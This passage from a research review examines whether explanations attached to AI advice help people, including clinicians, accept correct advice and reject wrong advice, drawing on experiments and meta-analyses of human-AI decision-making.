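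The difference between the tasks may arise because a student can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to translate a written description of a visual pattern back into shapes. This can't be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations were also in words and helped much less. The tasks also differed in the AI models used and in the quality of the explanations. The groups were small, and the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

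### Explanations for choosing job candidates

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) used a personnel-selection task in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. The task seems well suited to explanations, because each case had a correct answer that participants could find in the documents. Participants compared two-page CVs with a list of criteria for a head of quality management at a car company. Each participant judged 16 applicants, half of whom were suitable, and 75% of the advice was correct.

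Three of the five experiments, all with students, varied the explanation. In the first two, a heat map coloured the words that most influenced the AI's advice. Participants had 60 seconds per CV in one and unlimited time in the other. In the third, a bar for each criterion showed how far the applicant met it. The bar was green if the applicant met it fully and red if not.

The last column of the table applies only to wrong advice. It compares the odds of a right decision with and without the explanation, so a figure above 1 means the explanation helped people reject the advice.

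| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with advice only | Accuracy with advice and explanation | Odds ratio for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map, 60 seconds | 328 | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 1.26 |
| Heat map, unlimited time | 143 | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 0.75 |
| Bars | 320 | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 1.07 |

None of the three odds ratios differs significantly from 1, and they fall on both sides of 1. Wrong advice lowered accuracy to between 61% and 63%, about ten percentage points below that of people who had no advice. Time pressure doesn't explain the failure, since unlimited time made no difference.

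The bars also removed doubt that could have warned people of wrong advice. Compared with people who received no advice, people who received wrong advice were less confident in their decisions when they saw no explanation, as if something had struck them as odd, but more confident when they saw the bars.

Cecil and colleagues had expected the bars to make contradictions obvious, such as a row of green bars beside the verdict "unsuitable". But a green bar is the AI's claim that the applicant meets a criterion, and to check that claim the user has to go back to the CV, as she would have without the bar. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, we should not expect an explanation that saves so little work to reduce overreliance.

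Human-resources employees took part only in an experiment without explanations. Their accuracy fell to 56% when the advice was wrong, close to the students' 58% in the matching experiment, so some experience in the field did not protect them.

### Trust, responsibility and the wish to do it oneself

An explanation may help people examine the advice but also make them trust it more, and these effects could cancel out. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for both effects in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's classification and could change their answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to the classification. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it misclassified half the cars.

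On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 1.0 of the 12 cases and corrected a wrong answer in 0.6. Afterwards they rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the result.

Matschak and colleagues used these ratings to separate the two effects. Among people who rated the AI as equally competent and equally responsible, those who felt they understood it better switched to its wrong answers less often (an effect of −0.255). But people who felt they understood the AI also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and each of these went with more switches to wrong answers (0.211 and 0.217). The overall association was therefore

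−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

which means that people who felt they understood the AI adopted more of its mistakes.

These are correlations between survey answers and behaviour. Someone who likes the AI may rate it highly on all three questions and also follow it more, without one causing the other. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanation, and its correlation with switching to wrong answers was 0.105, small enough to be chance in a sample of 200. The study offers a believable reason why explanations so often make no difference, but it doesn't establish that these two effects caused the result.

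Explanations can also lead people to reject good advice. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had 609 people from Mechanical Turk run an imaginary bread shop. Each day they chose how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. In 30 of the rounds, everyone except a control group then saw an algorithm's recommendation and could adopt it. Some participants received only general information about the AI, and others learned why it made its recommendations, how it calculated them, or both.

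| Information about the algorithm | Share of recommendations adopted |
|---|---|
| General only | 45.2% |
| Why it recommends an order | 46.5% |
| How it calculates the order | 39.9% |
| Both | 35.7% |

The group with the fullest explanation followed the advice significantly less than the group with only general information. This was mostly underreliance, because only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm, and people would have earned about 10% more on average by always following it. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation convinced people they could work out a better order themselves.

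The bread-shop experiment also found that people can rely more on advice they trust less. When demand varied widely, from 50 to 950 loaves, participants adopted 48.3% of the recommendations and rated their trust at 3.8 out of 7. When demand stayed between 450 and 550, they adopted only 37.5% but rated their trust at 4.8. A good order often looks like a mistake when demand is erratic, which may explain the lower trust, but participants seem to have realised that they could do no better alone.

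### Knowing one's own limits

Besides helping people judge the AI, explanations can change how people judge their own ability. This matters because people who overrate themselves will reject advice they should accept. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested this with 149 German estate agents, who predicted the listing prices of four apartments. For each one, they chose whether to predict the price themselves or delegate the prediction to an AI whose answer they could not see. Some agents had studied charts beforehand showing how the AI generally used each feature, such as living space or year of construction.

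| | Expected share of own predictions to be right | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without charts | 54.2% | 10.8% |
| Agents with charts | 43.7% | 14.4% |

A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the listing price. The agents were overconfident, and the charts reduced the gap between their expected and actual accuracy from 43 to 29 percentage points. Nearly all of the reliable change was a drop in confidence, since the difference in actual accuracy could be due to chance. The agents' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not change significantly either. Agents who had seen the charts delegated more cases to the AI, and did so more effectively.

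A second experiment examined when this happens, with 200 finance professionals who predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. The charts lowered their confidence mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own. For example, a loan officer who thought it unimportant whether an applicant was a new client may discover that the model gives this great weight. She then has reason to doubt her judgement of new clients and to hand those cases over.

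The charts helped by giving people a more realistic idea of q, the chance in the earlier arithmetic that the person is right. An explanation can do this without revealing whether a particular output is correct. But the agents expected to be right five times as often as they were, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have made it more accurate. A plain report of their past results might have worked as well. The experiments also can't show whether the charts would help someone reject a wrong answer, because participants never saw the AI's answers before they decided.

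In the bread shop, by contrast, an explanation seems to have made people more confident in themselves. This may be because they saw a step-by-step calculation they could imitate, whereas a chart that contradicts an expert's own rules gives her a reason for doubt. Nobody has compared the two directly.

### Overreliance grows with use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but a doctor or loan officer may use the same system for years. Zhang and three colleagues wondered whether participants were becoming careless because typical experiments gave them so many tasks in a row, often between 20 and 50. In a 2023 study, they had 47 people classify 50 biographies by profession with an AI's help. One group did all 50 in a single session. The other did them in ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, and could choose when to start each one.

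Overreliance rose significantly over the 50 tasks in both groups. Participants agreed with the AI more often as they went on, and spent less time on each decision. The researchers had expected the breaks to keep people alert. The study was too small to show whether breaks slow the rise, but tiredness from one long session can't be the only cause.

Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning offers another possible cause. In the maze example, checking a clear explanation was worth 8.3 points and accepting the advice was worth 8, as long as the user thought that the AI was right 80% of the time. Suppose that after many good answers she comes to believe it is right 95% of the time. Accepting is now worth 9.5, while checking is worth

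10 − 0.5 − 0.05 × 6 = 9.2

so she stops checking. The explanation is as clear as it was on the first day, and if her belief is correct, the choice is a sensible one. But from then on she accepts every mistake the AI makes.

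## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people or students. Professionals might make better use of the same explanations, because a doctor, unlike a crowd worker, can recognise when a highlighted mark on a scan is irrelevant. Results for the professionals described so far are mixed. Human-resources employees did about as badly as students when the advice was wrong, whereas estate agents judged their own ability more realistically after studying charts of the AI's logic.

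There is far more evidence from medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies of healthcare staff working with AI, 88 of them about diagnosis. The most useful studies for this report vary the quality of the advice as well as the explanation, because researchers can only test whether an explanation helps doctors reject wrong advice if some of the advice is wrong.

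### Biased advice about respiratory failure

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such an experiment in the medical journal *JAMA*. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 were randomly assigned to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician read nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

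Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. The explanations were images meant to show the model's logic. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Healthcare Dive reports changes from this baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation | Difference |
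|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.0 | +2.3 |

The explanations restored about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost because of the biased model, and this gain could be due to chance. Clinicians who saw the biased model's explanations were still less accurate than clinicians with no AI.

A small improvement could still matter to a hospital. Suppose its model behaves like the biased one for a share b of patients and like the standard one for the rest. Without explanations, the model stops being worth having when

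2.9 × (1 − b) = 11.3 × b

which gives b = 20%. With explanations, the same calculation gives 33%. If the estimates were exact, explanations would let the hospital tolerate a considerably worse model. But the experiment could not distinguish the 2.3 points from zero, so a hospital can't count on that margin.

Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies. A patch of colour on an X-ray is easy to see, but it is much harder to work out from the patch that the model has a bias, and then to reach the right diagnosis without the model's help.

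### Four kinds of explanation and two levels of reliability

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, with an AI that gives its diagnosis in a chat. In it, 22 general practitioners in China diagnosed lung diseases that are easy to confuse, such as early cancer and tuberculosis. For each patient, the doctor had up to 90 seconds with the medical file, saw the AI's diagnosis and explanation, and then chose one of three diagnoses. Every doctor saw four formats of explanation, each with two versions of the AI, one of which made wrong suggestions more often.

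| Format | Accuracy | Seconds per case, more reliable AI | Seconds per case, less reliable AI | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 79 | 107 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 99 | 113 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 85 | 91 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 87 | 96 | 4.17 |

The format did not significantly affect accuracy, but the AI's reliability did. The doctors were right in 97.5% of cases with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. They also noticed the difference in reliability. With the less reliable AI, their average trust was 2.72 rather than 4.66, and they took 14 seconds longer per case, which Chu and colleagues think they may have spent checking the advice.

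The doctors trusted highlighted text the most, and eight of the 22 chose it as their favourite, but they were no more accurate with it than with the other formats.

Every doctor saw an explanation in every case, so these results can compare ways of explaining but can't show whether explanations help. The task was also too easy to reveal much about accuracy. Each doctor diagnosed 20 patients at each level of reliability, so the two accuracy figures amount to about 11 mistakes in 440 diagnoses with the more reliable AI and 20 in 440 with the less reliable one. The doctors had studied the file first, so they seldom needed an explanation to avoid a mistake.

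### Telling clinicians how uncertain the AI is

In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) tested the effect of uncertainty information in an online experiment with 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students. All participants received diagnostic recommendations from an AI. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a moderate amount and one saw a lot.

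Both amounts improved participants' mental model calibration, or how well their picture of the system matched the system itself. Both also reduced cognitive load, the mental effort that the task demands, perhaps because a doctor who knows which recommendations are doubtful no longer has to wonder about all of them equally. In Boyacı and colleagues' model, by contrast, explanations can increase the effort.

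Jaki and colleagues attribute the information's effect on appropriate reliance to participants' better mental model and improved cognitive load, but not to their feeling that the system was transparent. The larger amount of information did not increase that feeling. The researchers recommend providing a moderate amount.

This result, from people with medical training, is what Zhang and Hußmann would predict. But as in Matschak and colleagues' study of car valuations, the evidence that the mental models and the effort caused it is only correlational. Feeling that a model is transparent is also different from understanding it. And since no group saw an ordinary explanation without uncertainty information, we can't rank the two from this experiment.

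### Explanations added to a specialist's AI advice

In several experiments, specialists made the same kind of decision with plain AI advice and with explained advice. Two concerned melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that is hard to tell from a harmless mole. They are reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) and a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), clinicians judged the age of a fetus from ultrasound images.

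| Task | Participants | Without AI | With AI advice | With AI advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | Dermatologists | 66.2% right | 72.3% right | No significant further gain |
| Melanoma, 2025 | 76 dermatologists | | 79.9% right | 82.7% right |
| Brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% right | 87.7% right | 88.5% right |
| Age of a fetus | 10 clinicians | 23.5 days' error | 15.7 days' error | 14.3 days' error |

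The AI advice helped in every experiment where researchers measured its effect. Explanations added less, and the gain from them was statistically significant only in the 2025 melanoma experiment.

Chanda and colleagues wanted to improve on heat maps, which show which part of an image influenced a model but not why. If a heat map marks the lower left of a mole and the dermatologist finds something suspicious there, she will assume that the model responded to it, although she can't be sure, and may take the marking as confirmation of what she already believed. They therefore built a system that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. Compared with AI advice alone, the explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system, but not significantly more accurate. The students who solved visual puzzles with an AI's explanations had reacted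 similarly.

The follow-up is more favourable to explanations. The 2.8-point gain in accuracy was small but unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.013). With the explanations, 34 dermatologists became more accurate, 20 became less accurate and 22 did not change. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the gain came from accepting more right advice or rejecting more wrong advice.

### Ten clinicians who reacted in different ways

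The ultrasound experiment did measure appropriate reliance. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician judged 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model rated as similar, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like others she has seen at 30 weeks.

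Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician followed the model when it was closer to the truth than she was, or ignored it when it was further away. By this measure, reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians' confidence rose slightly, but their trust in the model did not.

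Individual results varied widely around the averages. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate, while some of the others became less accurate. Nothing the researchers asked beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit.

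Most of these clinicians would have done better by agreeing more with the model. Its average error was 9.4 days, so someone who copied its estimates would have beaten the group's average at every stage. When the clinicians were shown explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. Nicolson and colleagues note that sonographers normally measure the fetus and are not trained to judge its age by eye. Despite their expertise in ultrasound, they had little reason to trust their own estimates over the model's.

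### Explained advice about doses

Prescribing is harder to study, because often nobody knows the best dose. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors written cases of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommendation, or an AI's recommendation with a list of the features that most influenced it.

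The AI's recommendation moved fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with doctors who had no advice, and by 85 when it came with an explanation. Explanations didn't increase the AI's influence on the other drug either. The doctors rated them at only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and some commented that the listed features made little physiological sense. Even the doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow explained advice more closely than the other doctors did.

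That finding makes questionnaires look unreliable as a test of explanations. By contrast, Nicolson and colleagues found in an ultrasound study of only ten people that clinicians who called explanations helpful became more accurate. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns whether people follow the AI and the second concerns their accuracy. Strong and colleagues found that 41 of the 57 healthcare studies that measured trust relied on participants' own reports, so the reliability of questionnaires matters for much of the literature.

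In the sepsis experiment, explanations had little additional effect on what doctors prescribed. The results don't show whether the doctors were right to change their doses. Nagendran and colleagues did not show the doctors estimates of certainty, but suggest that doing so might have led them to follow the AI more.

They also describe an earlier experiment on psychiatric medication in which researchers gave clinicians intentionally poor recommendations. Explanations did not protect the clinicians from the bad advice, which matches Jabbour and colleagues' result in a different branch of medicine.

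### Experiments in which the AI was always right

The most encouraging medical results come from experiments that contained no wrong advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine for *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, and the researchers analysed the responses to six of them. For half of the patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on.

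The arrows improved non-radiologists' performance by 5.7% (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be chance. The two gains are not very different, so this is only weak evidence that arrows help non-specialists more. It is plausible, though, because a radiologist usually finds the abnormality from the written diagnosis alone, while an emergency doctor may need it pointed out. With arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI, non-radiologists were right 86.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for radiologists who had no arrows and believed the advice came from a colleague.

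However, the doctors gave their diagnosis by agreeing or disagreeing with the suggestion. Since every suggestion was right, their accuracy was the share of suggestions they accepted. An arrow would therefore have raised accuracy whether it helped them see a shadow or only looked authoritative. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to test an ideal case. They expect that their participants would also have failed to reject wrong advice, as doctors had in their previous study of the same X-rays. Nagendran and colleagues cite a similar finding from dermatology, where only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with an AI's wrong advice.

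*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of ideal case. The researchers asked 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who see patients by video or phone to diagnose strep throat, a bacterial infection, from a list of symptoms and a smartphone photograph. For the first four patients, participants saw the Centor score, a standard checklist that gives the probability of infection. For the next four, they saw a mock AI's diagnosis with one of three kinds of supporting information.

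| Shown to participants | Infections recognised | Healthy throats recognised | Healthy patients sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 30% |
| AI verdict with its general accuracy figures | 62% | 77% | 45% |
| AI verdict with the influence of each feature | 60% | 65% | 51% |
| AI verdict with similar cases | 62% | 90% | 40% |

The improvement over the Centor score is very large, but the comparison is unfair to the score. For patients who had the infection, the score gave a probability of only 11–17%, and a doctor who reads that figure will reasonably answer that the patient is probably healthy. The AI displayed the word "positive" and was always right. The difference is therefore weak evidence about the effect of explanations.

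Participants who saw the general accuracy figures, which contain no information about the individual patient, recognised as many infections as those who saw explanations. Participants who saw similar cases recognised more healthy throats than those who saw feature bars, but not significantly more than those who saw the accuracy figures. On this evidence, the clear verdict accounted for most of the effect.

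Participants who saw accuracy figures or feature bars also reported less trust in the AI than in the Centor score, even though they agreed with the AI more. They dealt with their doubts by sending more patients for throat swabs. A test takes time and money, but it shows whether a particular output is correct, which an explanation often doesn't.

### Where the explanations made a difference

Expertise alone does not account for when explanations helped. Dermatologists gained from explanations in one melanoma experiment but not significantly in the other, and neurosurgeons and intensive-care doctors gained little or nothing. Two features of the experiments better explain these differences.

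One difference between these experiments is whether the AI's advice is ever wrong. When it is always right, anything that makes doctors agree with it more often counts as a success. Jabbour and colleagues ran the clearest test of wrong advice, and explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from being misled.

The other is whether the doctor can compare the explanation with something she sees for herself. An emergency doctor can examine the patch of lung that an arrow points to, and a dermatologist can look for a familiar feature in a mole. A list of influential blood values doesn't make the right dose of fluid any clearer. A picture of another fetus helps only someone who can judge how similar the two fetuses are. This is close to Fok and Weld's condition that an explanation should let people check the answer.

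How the explanation was made matters too. A senior radiologist placed the arrows in Gaube and colleagues' study and other radiologists checked them, so the doctors were in effect looking where an expert told them to look. The neurosurgeons also saw parts of a scan highlighted, but the highlighting came from SmoothGrad, a method that marks the parts of an image to which a model is sensitive. An AI's heat map will help doctors as much as the arrows did only if it marks the actual abnormality, and it can't do that when the model has based its diagnosis on something irrelevant.

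There are too few experiments to test these reasons separately. The studies differ in the disease, the participants and the AI all at once, and many are weak. The 2026 review of explanations in medical imaging rated only eight of the studies it covered (16%) as having a low risk of bias, and one of those eight used non-expert participants.

### Vignettes without consequences

Even experienced doctors may decide differently when their decisions won't affect a real patient. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew their diagnoses would not affect anyone's treatment, which may have changed how much they relied on the advice. The same limitation applies to the other experiments described here that used written cases or stored images.

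Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested directly whether stakes matter, but the 52 participants were lay people. They diagnosed a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures from images resembling X-rays. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of a set of symptoms. Each participant judged 40 images alone and then again with an AI that judged 28 of them correctly.

The raised-stakes group learned that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive. They could earn a bonus of £4.50 but would lose part or all of it if their accuracy fell below 90%. The other group learned that the disease was mild, and their bonus was £1.50 with a threshold of 75%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

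People with more at stake took longer to decide with AI but were no more accurate, and they accepted more of the AI's wrong advice. When participants had answered correctly on their own and the AI was wrong, the typical person kept the right answer 42% of the time in the low-stakes group and 33% of the time in the raised-stakes group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

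Johnson concludes that people under pressure deferred to wrong advice more as they deliberated longer. The figures support a milder reading. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer (by one standard deviation) had about three times the odds of keeping a right answer against the AI's wrong one. In the raised-stakes group, the odds ratio was

3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99

so taking longer made practically no difference. Deliberation stopped protecting people from wrong advice, but it did not make them more likely to follow it.

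In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, by contrast, higher pay reduced overreliance. The difference may come from the tasks, since extra effort solves a maze but may not settle whether a creature's posture counts as a symptom. When it doesn't, following the AI may seem safer. Many clinical decisions are similarly unclear, as were the hard biographies in Zhang's study.

The experiment doesn't show how a doctor would react to a real patient. A few pounds are a small stake, and the two groups did not differ in how important they considered the diagnosis, with a median rating of 5 out of 5 in both. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that doctors will become more selective about AI advice just because a decision is serious.

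Doctors at work also have options that vignettes leave out. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or order a test, as many of Gomez and colleagues' participants wanted to do. An experiment that makes her name a disease at once may exaggerate the harm that wrong advice would do in a hospital. But tiredness, competing tasks and months of good advice make overreliance more likely at work.

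Some experiments are more realistic. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), doctors examined a mannequin in a mock intensive-care unit while a researcher playing the nurse asked for a prescription. Other researchers have put pilots in simulators or watched radiologists at work. Data on patients' outcomes would be better still, but they are rare. Strong and colleagues found 26 healthcare studies of AI in treatment decisions and planning, only four of which judged the AI by patients' clinical outcomes.

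## Meta-analyses of explanations and of human-AI decisions

In several of the experiments described so far, accuracy was one to three percentage points higher with explanations, but most of the experiments were too small to rule out chance as the cause of such a gain. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects because it pools the results of many experiments.

Researchers combine studies that scored people differently by using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of individual scores. They also measure heterogeneity, which is how much results vary between studies beyond what chance would produce. When heterogeneity is high, the average result across studies may be a poor guide to any particular hospital or bank.

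A common version, Hedges' g, corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of six percentage points.

### What explanations add to the advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles in which people classified cases. People given AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people given AI advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation is again 12 percentage points, these effects are about six points and one point. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

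The results varied a great deal in the first comparison and moderately in the second. When Haag removed five unusual results from the 68 in the second comparison, most of the excess variation disappeared and the average hardly changed, at 0.10. A very small gain therefore appears typical. The five exceptions may be the most informative, but Haag did not test what set them apart.

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted its result. Common problems were unclear random assignment and excluding participants afterwards. The table gives the effect of adding an explanation to AI advice.

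| Risk of bias | Effect | 95% interval | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 0.02 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | <0.01 |

The middle row contains an error. Its 95% interval includes zero, so the p-value should be above 0.05, and the interval implies a value of about 0.13. The comparison with unaided people has a similar problem. For studies with some concerns, Haag's table gives an interval of −0.08 to 0.81 and a p-value below 0.001, but the text gives p = 0.06.

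If the intervals are right, only the studies with a high risk of bias show a clear gain from explanations. Without those studies, the average falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer statistically significant. Explanations could still help, since even the low-risk studies are compatible with a gain of 0.14, or nearly two percentage points in the example. Haag was lenient in counting a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan.

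### Types of explanation

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimated improvement over AI advice alone was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones (interval −0.14 to 0.27), and −0.02 for counterfactual ones (−0.26 to 0.21). The last two intervals are wide, so the types could still differ.

Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well its form suits the mental steps of the task. This resembles Fok and Weld's argument about verification, but the meta-analysis tests neither idea, because it groups explanations by form. It would put a highlighted sentence that confirms where Einstein was born in the same group as highlighted praise in a film review, although only the first lets a reader check the answer.

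Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) analysed nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Explained advice beat no help by 0.59 and AI advice alone by 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30). The second effect was not significant, but was close to Haag's 0.09. The main change since 2022 is that more data have narrowed the interval. The two analyses share some studies, so they are not fully independent.

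Schemmer and colleagues also calculated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so a designer who added an explanation could not have known whether to expect harm or benefit.

Neither analysis cleanly separates explanations from confidence scores. Schemmer and colleagues counted displayed confidence scores as explanations, including the one in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income task. In Haag's analysis, some of the people who received AI advice without an explanation also saw a confidence score. Those studies measure what an explanation adds to a prediction with a score, which may be less than it adds to a prediction without one.

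### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so it did not achieve complementary performance.

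Combinations of people and AI outperformed both alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same design and the same AI accuracy across different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
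| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The figures are consistent with this. By the formula given earlier, someone who followed the AI in 78% of disagreements, without any idea of when it was right, would reach

55 + 0.78 × (73 − 55) = 69%

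on the hotel reviews. Participants may therefore have had no ability to tell good advice from bad on that task. Indiscriminate reliance can't explain the birds, because it always leaves accuracy somewhere between the person's and the AI's.

### Explanations and confidence as moderators

Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether results differed when experiments showed people an explanation or a confidence score. A null result for confidence would count against Zhang and Hußmann's view.

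| Shown to participants | Number of effects | Compared with the better of the two alone | Compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 |
| Confidence | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 |
| No confidence | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 |

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on both. The p-values in their supplement do not match some of these intervals, so the intervals are the better guide.

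The null result for confidence is weak evidence against the uncertainty view. Human-AI teams came 0.17 closer to the better of the human or AI alone in experiments that displayed confidence than in those that did not. A rough calculation that treats the two averages as independent gives a range of −0.11 to 0.45 for the true difference, which includes both slight harm and a substantial benefit. The 0.17 does not support the view either, because the order reverses when the teams are compared with people alone.

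The experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and any of these differences could hide an effect of the display or create the appearance of one. The researchers recorded only whether participants saw a confidence score, so a score with good discrimination counts the same as one with none. They had not preregistered confidence as a moderator.

The same caution applies to explanations, whose effect has a rough range of −0.31 to 0.23. Haag's estimate of 0.09 is well within that range. It is more precise partly because it compares people in the same experiment doing the same task with and without explanations. None of these meta-analyses makes that comparison for confidence scores.

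### An update that AI agents produced

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October 2026 for generative AI only, and had AI agents do most of the work:

1. The agents started from 1,759 records that database searches and earlier reviews had supplied, and followed citations to and from each paper they accepted. This produced 15,495 records.
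2. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers.
3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effects from them.
4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked random samples of these decisions.

People working with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20 but did not reverse it, so only its size is uncertain.

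The shortfall could have grown since 2024 because AI became more accurate, even if people did not become worse at using it. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone and follows the AI in 60% of disagreements, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she is right 76% of the time, four points below the AI. If the AI's accuracy rises to 90%, hers rises to 82%, but the shortfall grows to eight points.

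People working with AI gained more over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations than in those where it didn't (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests. The result is also poor evidence that explanations make people more selective about which advice they accept, since accepting more advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are would raise their accuracy even if they were no more selective.

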